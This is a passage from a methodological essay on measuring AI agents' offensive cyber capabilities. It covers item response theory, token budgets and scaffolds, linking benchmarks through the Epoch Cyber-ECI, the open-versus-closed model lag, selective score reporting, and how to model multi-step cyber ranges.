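None of these studies estimates the effect of the token budget separately. Bulut's pairing term absorbs it, along with the effects of different scaffold versions, and Hardy and colleagues treat each reasoning-effort setting as a different model.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fixed amount of extra computing could improve a cyber agent's performance. They started with an openly available model that solved 58% of a set of beginners' capture-the-flag tasks in a single attempt. They then used the equivalent of eight hours on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36, either to make more or longer attempts or to improve the agent, without help from an outside expert or a stronger model. The best use of this computing raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase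 of more than 40%.

The starting figure is a pass@1 score while the higher one allows repeated tries, so this result does not mean that the model became 40% better at hacking. The gain is still real for an attacker who can retry freely. Wei and colleagues therefore separate targets that an attacker can reset, or copy and practise on, from targets that keep state between attempts and may lock the attacker out. Extra compute helped most on the first kind. The model was weak and the tasks were easy by present standards, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to current agents, but later work by Lyptus Research and AISI also found large gains from bigger budgets.

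The formula probably needs a separate budget slope for each model, as well as a separate starting level, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For example, suppose agent A has an ability of 0 logits at 2 million tokens and gains 1 logit from a tenfold increase in tokens, while agent B has an ability of 0.5 and gains 0.2. B leads by 0.5 logits at 2 million tokens, but A leads by 0.3 at 20 million.

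### A fixed budget or a curve

Evaluators can give every agent the same low budget, or they can report ability as a curve over a range of budgets.

The low budget costs less to run. Like AISI's token limit, it keeps conditions the same from year to year and leaves some tasks that strong agents fail. But in the example above, it would rank B first and not show that A overtakes B at higher budgets. Attackers also don't have to keep to the limit, so an estimate from a low budget may badly understate how dangerous an agent is.

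A curve of success against token budget shows both the starting level and the slope. Measuring it can be expensive, especially on long tasks, but an evaluator does not have to run every budget separately. If an agent works with a limit of 50 million tokens and the evaluator records when it succeeds, the same run shows whether it would have succeeded within 2 million or 10 million. This shortcut fails if the agent knows its budget and paces itself to fit. It also doesn't reduce the cost of the longest runs, which are mostly on tasks the agent never solves.

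Wei and colleagues recommend raising the limits until results stop improving, and showing that they have stopped. If results are still improving at the largest budget an evaluator can afford, the best result is only a lower bound on what the agent could do. It may be better to plot results against money than against tokens, because a token from a small model costs less than one from a large model, and attackers are usually limited by money.

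The case for the curve is stronger because the curve can include the low-budget result as one of its points. To compare results, evaluators then need only agree on that point and its scaffold. Bulut similarly advises running every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. These shared runs make it possible to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

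The reference scaffold will understate what a model can do in the best setup, so a judgement about danger needs a second estimate from the strongest scaffold available. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes both kinds of forecast, and warns that the best scaffold almost always differs between results. A trend in the best results therefore mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds. An evaluator who can take only two measurements should take one with the common scaffold and budget, and one with the best scaffold and the largest budget available. The difference between them is a minimum estimate of how much the common test understates the model's ability.

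## Putting different cyber benchmarks on one scale

Most cyber results come from test suites that different organisations built and ran, each on its own selection of models. To compare these results, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale, which is called linking. Linking works only if the suites share tasks or agents.

### Shared tasks and shared agents

Suppose two evaluators each fit a Rasch model to their own suite and set zero at the average ability of the agents they tested. Five tasks appear in both suites, with an average difficulty of 0.4 on the first scale and −0.6 on the second. Since the tasks are identical, the gap of 1.0 logit must come from the different zero points, apart from random error. The second evaluator tested stronger agents, which made the same tasks look easier.

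Adding 1.0 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale removes the gap. An agent with an ability of 0.3 on the second scale moves to 1.3, which puts it above an agent with an ability of 0.9 on the first scale.

Shared agents can link the scales in the same way. If three agents attempted both suites and averaged 0.2 on the first scale and −0.8 on the second, the evaluator again shifts the second scale up by 1.0. This assumes that the agents ran with the same scaffold and token budget both times. If discrimination varies between tasks, the evaluator must also match the units, for instance by stretching one scale until the shared tasks have the same spread on both.

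The estimated shift has its own error. If the five shared tasks individually suggest shifts of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 logits, the average is 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.17. An error in the shift moves all the second suite's agents up or down by the same amount, so it affects every comparison between the two suites but none within the second suite. Adding tasks can reduce this error only if both suites use them.

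The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, links cyber benchmarks through AI models tested on more than one of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits a single Rasch model to results from ExploitBench, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. On its scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success on a task by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. CAISI had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks, so it used the fit to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32% of the whole set.

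### A whole benchmark as one task

CAISI could do this because it had results for individual tasks. Many organisations publish only an average score for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with those averages by treating a whole benchmark as if it were a single task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give its equation:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

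C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of a task and an average score in place of a chance of success.

The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. On a benchmark with two tasks, of difficulty −2 and 2, an agent of ability 0 averages 50% and an agent of ability 1 averages 61%. If both tasks had a difficulty of 0, the second agent would average 73%. A wide spread of difficulties therefore gives a shallow curve, which separates models less sharply but over a larger range of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

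Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and reported scores, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI has since switched the general index to a Bayesian version. It now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information. It also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale's zero and unit.

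There is some evidence that combining benchmarks in this way helps. Capability on the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

### What the averages leave out

Using averages loses much of what makes item response theory useful. Two models with a score of 50% look the same even if they solved different halves of the benchmark. With only averages, an evaluator also can't check for faulty tasks or link two benchmarks through the tasks they share.

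The weighting also becomes arbitrary. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any results. The cyber version of the index does something similar by counting AISI's capture-the-flag tasks as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. The split shows which levels a model can manage, which a single average would hide, but it gives AISI's suite four scores where Cybench has one. A least-squares fit also gives a score based on 40 tasks the same weight as one based on 1,507.

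Average scores also cannot determine the shape of the curve relating capability to score. Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit about equally well. The choice matters most for saturated benchmarks, where a rise from 97% to 99% implies a much larger gain in capability on the curve than on the straight line.

In return, the index covers far more benchmarks than any collection of task-level results could, and therefore a wider range of difficulty.

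### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber-ECI

The Cyber-ECI applies the same equation to offensive cyber skill. For the June 2026 version, Epoch AI gathered scores on 15 benchmark suites from several public sources.

| Who published the scores | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| AISI | Capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers; two cyber ranges |
| Benchmark creators and public leaderboards, for the most part | Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Microsoft's CTI-REALM |
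| AI developers, on tests they built or adapted | OpenAI's CTF set, OpenAI's cyber ranges, OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench |
| AI developers, on a test built by Irregular | CyScenarioBench |
| Lyptus Research | InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash |
| XBOW, a security company | XBOW-Web |

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit, and only CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence. The index is therefore a much weaker measure of the ability to find unknown flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that tests this ability from source code.

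The current version uses 34 cyber benchmarks in addition to those in the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a calculation with two stages. The first stage fits all the cyber and general benchmarks jointly to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Many models have both cyber and general scores, and these models link the two sets of benchmarks. The second stage holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

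This procedure cannot show whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability. If cyber ability had grown exactly twice as fast, doubling the slope of every cyber benchmark would fit the scores just as well as doubling the growth in ability. Epoch AI warns that its method makes every domain rise at the general index's pace, so the Cyber-ECI cannot show that models are improving faster at hacking than at mathematics. The index can still detect a single model that jumps ahead of the others.

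A model needs only two cyber scores to get a Cyber-ECI value. To estimate the uncertainty in that value, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a new set of scores at random from the model's scores, allowing repeats, and estimates its capability again each time. With two scores, a quarter of these draws contain only the first score, a quarter only the second, and half contain both. If the two scores imply similar capabilities, the uncertainty interval will be narrow even though there is very little evidence behind it. Epoch AI also includes the uncertainty in the benchmarks' difficulties, which widens the interval somewhat.

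### What a ceiling does

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales benchmarks that contain unsolvable tasks. It divides each CyberGym score by 0.95 and each ExploitGym score by 0.65, the estimated shares of tasks that a perfect agent could solve. A raw ExploitGym score of 40% becomes 62%, which raises its logit by 0.88, from −0.41 to 0.47.

The correction raises scores by more logits the closer they are to the ceiling, so the benchmark's difficulty can't absorb it as it would a uniform rise. Under the same 65% ceiling, a raw score of 10% rises by 0.49 logits and a raw score of 60% by 2.08. Even with a ceiling as high as CyberGym's, a raw score of 90% becomes 94.7%, which doubles the odds of success.

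Epoch AI found that its June results hardly changed with any ExploitGym ceiling of 50% or more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with 157 and 120 successes, were both far below any plausible ceiling, so the gap between them grows only slightly, from 0.32 logits with no ceiling to 0.35 with a ceiling of 65% and 0.39 with one of 50%.

That reassurance no longer holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose later score of 42.4% converts to 0.43 logits if the ceiling is 70% and 0.88 if it is 60%. The benchmark's creators gave 60% to 70% as the range for the ceiling. To measure the newest models on ExploitGym, someone would have to establish which of its vulnerabilities permit the required attack.

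CyberGym has a different problem, which is that its instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time, so many of the remaining failures may be crashes through the wrong flaw. For this reason, Epoch AI suspects that even the 95% ceiling is too high.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

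Epoch AI drew a straight trend line through the Cyber-ECI scores since early 2025. In June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The equation shows how the nearly saturated benchmarks used in the first comparisons could make these models look equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 130, two models with capabilities of 162 and 165 would score 99.2% and 99.5%, a difference that one faulty task could hide. If the difficulty were 165, they would score 39% and 50%. The distance between two strong models on the index therefore depends on the harder benchmarks.

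The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates the effect with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would determine a model's capability to within about 0.75 points. A score of 95% would determine it only to within about 4 points, though this second figure is especially rough.

Two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, which added to the confusion. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April was much stronger. Epoch AI enters the two checkpoints as separate models. If it had pooled them under one name, the index would have produced a single capability estimate somewhere between the two, and a narrow interval around that estimate would not have revealed the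 mistake.

The case for a large jump is good but depends on a handful of tests. Much of the April version's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, and its perfect score on SCONE-Bench is based on Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. But the index also omits a result that would have favoured Mythos. The April version completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI had not published the average number of steps completed, so Epoch AI could not convert the result into a score.

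The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but that alone doesn't put the order of the models in doubt, because an error in the trend line would move both estimates together. The size of the lead is less certain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the October scores as 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5. In May, Epoch AI equated 8 points on the general index with four months of progress, and at that rate a 3-point lead is about a month and a half. The June figures implied a lead closer to four months. The conversion is crude and the scores are rounded. Epoch AI also refits the index as new data arrive, so an older model's score can change without a new test.

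### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matter for security because their developers can't withdraw them or watch how people use them. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses the Cyber-ECI to measure how far these models trail the best closed models. The top open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

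| Model | Released or reported | Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | October 2026 report | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 report | 171 |

GLM-5.3 scores between a closed model from March and one from April, which gives the estimate of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

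Other methods give similar or slightly smaller gaps. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. These estimates cover different models and months, so they need not match, but their rough agreement is better evidence for a lag of several months than any single estimate.

At least two biases could affect such comparisons, in opposite directions. The first model to reach a given level is more likely than usual to have had a lucky score. *How far behind are open models?* notes that this could favour closed models, because benchmarks usually test more of them, and so make the gap look too long. But Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look too short.

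### Scores that nobody publishes

The equation leaves out missing scores. This is harmless if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been, but that may not hold because developers choose which benchmarks to report.

Suppose two models are equally able, and each benchmark score misses a model's true level by a random amount, typically half a logit. The first model's developer publishes all four of its scores, and the second model's developer publishes only its best two of four. On average, the second model will look about 0.33 logits more able than the first. Running more benchmarks will not remove this bias if the second developer keeps publishing only the better half of its scores.

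In CAISI's own runs, which model scored higher depended on the benchmark. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but trailed it by 66% to 71% on CTF-Archive. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but either company could have made its own model look stronger by publishing only the benchmark on which it scored higher.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the problem. Epoch AI reduces it for the general index by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not a model does well.

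Ho and colleagues also tested for selective reporting and for training towards particular benchmarks. They divided recent benchmarks into those that at least one leading developer had reported publicly and those that none had, then estimated every model's capability from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Differences of that size were fairly common when they divided the benchmarks at random, so the test gave no clear evidence of either practice.

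This result is only weak evidence that cyber scores are unbiased. With about twenty benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Cybench was the only cyber benchmark in the collection, and it dates from a time when cyber results mattered less to a model's reputation. Developers also publish a larger share of the evidence on cyber skill than on other skills, often from tests that outsiders cannot run.

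Private tests that only one developer's models have taken do little to distort comparisons between developers. If only OpenAI's models have been tested on OpenAI's cyber ranges, the fit can account for high scores with a lower difficulty estimate for the ranges, so those scores can't place all of OpenAI's models above Anthropic's. They mostly affect the order and spacing of OpenAI's own models. A comparison between the two companies depends almost entirely on the benchmarks that both companies' models have taken.

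Differences in scoring rules also do less harm between benchmarks than within one. Counting the best of eight attempts makes SCONE-Bench easier for every model, and the benchmark's estimated difficulty can account for most of that effect, but not for the effect of a rule that applies only to some models. Epoch AI therefore treats OpenAI's CTF set before and after a change of setup as two benchmarks. It uses only the 100-million-token runs from AISI's ranges, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving long before its own limit of 10 million. It also checked with Irregular that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench were comparable. It could not confirm any details about XBOW-Web beyond the published chart.

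The general index allows more variation in test conditions. Its external scores generally come from different scaffolds. When a model has several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest, so a developer that tries more settings will tend to get a higher score.

In further checks, Ho and colleagues found that admitting models with fewer scores produced more outliers but left most capability estimates about the same. They also refitted the model 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. The estimated pace of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set. These checks support the overall trend, but the order of the leading models could still change if a few benchmarks were removed. The checks did not cover the cyber version.

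### The case for fixed anchor tasks

Anchoring the general index to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 only sets its zero point and unit, so it does not help with missing scores.

An independent evaluator could help by keeping a fixed, private set of, say, 30 cyber tasks as anchors. It would run every new model on all of them with the same scaffold and token budget, and commit in advance to publishing the results, so selective reporting could not affect those scores. With results for each task, the evaluator could also check whether the anchors still behaved as before.

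Thirty anchor tasks that a model solves half the time would measure its ability with a standard error of about 0.37 logits. That is too imprecise to rank the leading models but precise enough to link benchmarks. If ten models attempted both the anchors and a developer's private suite, the error in their average ability would be only about 0.12 logits, and the evaluator could use that average to place the suite on the common scale. The evaluator could then use the suite's own tasks for finer comparisons.

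Anchors that leak or become too easy need replacing. An evaluator can replace a few at a time, running the old and new tasks on the same models before retiring the old ones. Each replacement adds a small error to the link between the old and new scores. If every link has an independent error of 0.2 logits, four links have a combined error of 0.4 logits. A comparison between this year's models and those of several generations ago will therefore always be less certain than one between two models that attempted the same anchors.

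## One cyber ability or several, and tasks that depend on each other

A common scale for cyber benchmarks makes sense only if they all measure the same ability. If one suite contains mostly website attacks and another mostly long network intrusions, an agent may be strong on one and weak on the other, and changing the anchor tasks won't fix that. The scale also depends on local independence, which fails when an agent must finish one task before it can start the next.

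### How one number can hide two skills

A multidimensional model gives each agent several abilities instead of one. With two skills, the two-parameter formula becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the agent's abilities at the two skills, a₁ and a₂ are the task's discriminations on those skills, and d sets how hard the task is overall. A task that needs only the first skill has a₂ = 0. In this formula, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other. That is doubtful for many cyber tasks, because an agent that can't find a flaw gains nothing from being good at exploiting it. For such tasks it may be better to calculate a separate chance of success for each skill and multiply the two chances.

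Suppose agent A has an ability of 2 at attacking websites and 0 at analysing compiled programs, while agent B has 0 at the first and 2 at the second. If every task has a difficulty of 1, A solves 73% of the website tasks and 27% of the program tasks, and B does the reverse. The table shows how a Rasch model with a single ability for each agent would fit these results.

| Suite of 200 tasks | Agent A solves | Agent B solves | A's estimated lead |
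|---|---|---|---|
| 160 website, 40 program | 64% | 36% | 1.1 logits |
| 100 website, 100 program | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40 website, 160 program | 36% | 64% | −1.1 logits |

The standard error of the lead is only about 0.2 logits in each row. An evaluator with the first suite would be confident that A is more able, and one with the last suite would be just as confident that B is. Adding tasks to each suite in the same proportions would make both evaluators more confident.

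Letting discrimination vary between tasks doesn't solve this. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that under the two-parameter model, the agent with the higher ability has the higher predicted chance of success on every task. Discrimination changes only the size of the gap between two agents' predicted chances.

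To estimate several abilities, an evaluator can list in advance which ones each task requires. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, did this for mathematics, linking each question to some of 35 abilities and estimating all 35 for 41 language models. Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in each of three question sets. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from any two sets had a rank correlation above 0.5. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten questions were unstable.

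Cyber suites reach that limit quickly. A suite of forty capture-the-flag tasks spread evenly over five kinds of puzzle has only eight of each, so most suites can measure at most two or three broad skills separately.

### Security knowledge and practical skill

Security knowledge is the clearest candidate for a separate skill. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave several language models multiple-choice questions and practical tasks, and some models ranked differently on the questions than on the tasks.

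| Model | SecEval (knowledge) | CyberMetric (knowledge) | Cybench (puzzles) | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% | Not reported |

The model alias0 beat GPT-5 on these two knowledge tests and on two others about threat intelligence, but it had half GPT-5's success rate on Cybench and on the ranges. It also beat alias1, its enhanced version, by six points on SecEval and then solved fewer than half as many Cybench puzzles. (Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes both alias models.)

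A single ability could explain part of this. The CyberMetric scores are all within two points of each other, as they would be on a nearly saturated test, so models with similar knowledge scores may still differ in ability. But saturation only compresses scores and can't reverse their order. Chance could reverse it, since alias0 and alias1 differ by only about six puzzles on Cybench, and two equally able models would differ by that much nearly one time in ten. The several reversals together are better evidence of more than one ability than any single reversal is.

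If evaluators put CyberMetric's 10,000 knowledge questions and Cybench's 40 tasks into one response matrix, the estimated ability would almost entirely reflect knowledge. They can avoid this by giving the knowledge questions their own scale.

### Short tasks and long attack chains

Practical tasks may also require more than one skill. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. For GLM-5.2, the two ends of that estimate came from different kinds of test. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels of AISI's narrow tasks. If a single ability explained performance on both kinds of test, GLM-5.2 should also have matched Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Claude Opus 4.5, which is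 almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI ranks below the leading cyber models of its time. A single figure for the gap, such as the six to seven months from the Cyber-ECI, can't show this difference between the narrow tasks and the range.

The token limits also differed, at 2.5 million per attempt for the narrow tasks and 100 million for the range. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, because each open-weight model matched the same closed model when AISI ran a larger set of narrow tasks with 50 million tokens. AISI still treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The results would point to a separate skill only if models stall because they can't plan and keep working over a long attack, and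 AISI can't tell whether that is the reason or whether they lack the cyber skill for a particular step.

People who have watched agents work tend to attribute their failures to poor planning. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as analysing a network, but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems when ten language models attempted ten capture-the-flag challenges. Most of the agents could use the tools, but they repeated failed commands, redid work because they hadn't saved the results, and sometimes gave up early. All ten ran in the same general-purpose scaffold, which may have caused some of these failures.

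### Nearly equal totals, different strengths

Outside cybersecurity, researchers have enough data to study such reversals in detail. Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their formula adds one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − distance

The software places every model and every question on a two-dimensional map, and the last term is the distance between the model and the question. Two models of equal ability can therefore succeed on different questions. The software estimates the positions from the results, so the researchers don't have to list the skills beforehand.

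OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models built on Meta's Llama 3, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives and Smaug was better at a type of logic puzzle. Another pair's totals differed by 14, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two models was right.

Some of these differences have little to do with skill. In a task about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Another model did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, presumably because each habitually gave one answer. The map still improved predictions of held-out answers after Luo and colleagues accounted for such habits, so it also captured other differences.

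Cyber evaluators should be wary of the same mistake with capture-the-flag tasks, even though these don't have yes-or-no answers. A second dimension in the results may reflect a habit, such as handling one tool badly, rather than a distinct hacking skill. Such a habit could even make a set of tasks look biased towards one developer's models.

### When one score is enough

Defenders of a single score can reply that different skills usually improve together, and that an imperfect summary is still useful. This reply is stronger when the agents being compared are further apart. Suppose two skills have a correlation of 0.9 across agents, and both vary by the same amount. If one agent's average over the two skills is a standard deviation higher than another's, the chance that it is behind on one of the skills is less than 1 in 500. If its average is only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, the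 chance is about 75%.

A high correlation between two rankings of all the models is poor evidence that the order at the top is right. When Luo and colleagues corrected BIG-Bench Hard results for each model's answer habits, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 28 of the original top 50 models stayed in the top 50. With a more detailed correction, the correlation was 0.98 and 40 of them stayed.

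Skills also look more closely related when the data cover several years of progress, because a model from 2026 will beat one from 2024 at almost everything.

A single score can separate generations of models and show a trend, as long as the evaluator states the mix of tasks behind it, but it is a poor way to rank the leading models. Evaluators concerned about autonomous attacks on company networks should report cyber range results separately, because on narrow tasks alone GLM-5.2 would have looked several months closer to the frontier than it was on The Last Ones.

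### Steps an agent never tried

Local independence lets software calculate the probability of an agent's whole record by multiplying the probabilities of the separate results. The assumption seems to hold fairly well for ordinary question sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a standard check, which subtracts the predicted probability of success from each actual result and tests whether the remainders for two questions are correlated across models. The adjusted correlation was above 0.20 for about 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, and for 0.2% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

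A cyber range breaks the assumption by design, because its steps form a chain. An agent that can't get past step 6 of The Last Ones completes five steps, fails one and never tries the other 26. If an evaluator treats the steps as 32 separate tasks, the response matrix will contain 27 failures, even though the agent tried only one of those steps. *Modeling Sequential Dependencies in Progressive Matrices* (Myszkowski and Storme, 2024) mentions the same fault in timed exams, where examiners may mark questions as wrong when the candidate never reached them.

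The effect on the estimate can be severe. Suppose every step has a difficulty of 0:

| Results counted | Successes | Failures | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 steps | 5 | 27 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| Only the steps the agent tried | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Counting the untried steps as failures lowers the agent's estimated ability by more than three logits and cuts the standard error by more than half. The smaller error is false precision, because 26 of the 32 results contain no evidence about the agent. Running the range ten more times wouldn't help much if the agent kept getting stuck at step 6, since the evaluator would still learn nothing about the later steps.

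In practice, evaluators estimate the difficulties from the same results, so some of the error caused by dependence between steps goes into the difficulty estimates. A late step will look very hard simply because few agents reach it. An agent that completes step 20 has also completed the 19 before it, so results on the steps are far more correlated than results on independent tasks would be. Software fitting the two-parameter model will therefore tend to give the steps high discriminations, which gives the range too much weight in the agent's estimated ability.

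A milder version of this problem occurs in reading tests, where several questions refer to one passage. Psychometricians call such a group of questions a testlet. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* summarises earlier findings that ignoring testlets exaggerates the precision of ability estimates and biases the estimated difficulties and discriminations.

One remedy adds a term for how well each test-taker does on each testlet. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) notes that the resulting model is a special case of a multidimensional model. For cyber agents, this would give each agent a small extra ability for each range. An evaluator would need several ranges to separate these extra abilities from the general one.

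Myszkowski and Storme tried another remedy on a test of abstract reasoning in which later puzzles reuse rules from earlier ones. Their model lets success on one puzzle change the odds of success on the next. It fitted the data better than the ordinary two-parameter model and gave more conservative standard errors. This approach would suit tasks where completing one step makes later steps easier, but not strict chains, where an agent that fails a step has no chance of completing the next.

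### What the average number of steps can show

AISI usually reports the average number of steps an agent completes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the latest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

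These averages don't treat the 32 steps as independent results, but they do give every step equal weight. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the chain. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, or 43% of the 14 hours it then estimated for the whole range. The later steps therefore take longer on average, so completing five more steps is probably worth more near the end than near the start.

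An average also doesn't show how much the runs differ. An agent that averages 10 steps may stop near step 10 every time, or it may stop at step 4 in half its runs and step 16 in the other half. The first pattern suggests that one hard step is stopping the agent, while the second suggests that luck has a large effect on how far it gets.

Counting only completed ranges would lose even more information. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time, so ten runs would most likely produce no completions. At 98% per step, it would complete the range 52% of the time. This raises the chance of success at each step by 1.7 logits and the chance of completing the whole range by 3.4, so a moderate improvement in skill can look like a sudden jump. This matters when comparing the February results with those of May 2026, by which time AISI had seen both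 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 complete The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Three ways to model partial credit

An evaluator can treat the whole range as one task with a score from 0 to 32, rather than treating the steps as separate tasks. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, describes three families of models for such ordered scores. All three use an ability θ and a difficulty b for each level of the score, but b means something different in each family.

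For example, an agent with an ability of 1 might attempt a chain of three steps with difficulties of 0, 2 and 0. Its chances of completing the steps, if it reaches them, are 73%, 27% and 73%. It completes no steps 27% of the time, only one 53% of the time, two 5% of the time and all three 14% of the time. The table shows the value of b at which each model would match these results.

| Model | θ − b is the log-odds of | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
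|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response | Completing at least this many steps | 0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Partial credit | Finishing with this many steps instead of one fewer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Sequential | Completing this step after reaching it | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The graded response model describes how far agents get, so its difficulties cannot fall from one level to the next. The model therefore makes the third step look hardest, even though that step is as easy as the first. An evaluator who treated the three steps as separate tasks would also wrongly conclude that the third is the hardest.

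The partial credit model compares neighbouring scores, so its difficulty for the second step depends only on runs that end with one or two steps, not on those that go on to finish. As with the ordinary Rasch model, if every agent attempts the same ranges equally often, ranking agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by the average number of steps completed.

The sequential model recovers the true difficulties because it reflects how a chain works. An agent tries a step only after completing the one before, and the model leaves untried steps out of the calculation. Later steps can be easier than earlier ones, as Tutz notes. The model is therefore the natural choice for cyber ranges, but it still assumes that one ability applies at every step, and too few agents may reach the last steps to estimate their difficulty reliably.

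The evaluator must also record why each run ended. If an agent runs out of tokens at step 10, it hasn't failed step 11. Statisticians call such a result censored, because observation stopped before the outcome was known. Agents on AISI's ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens, so counting every stop as a failure would mistake a limited token budget for a lack of skill.

### ExploitBench and checkpoint scores

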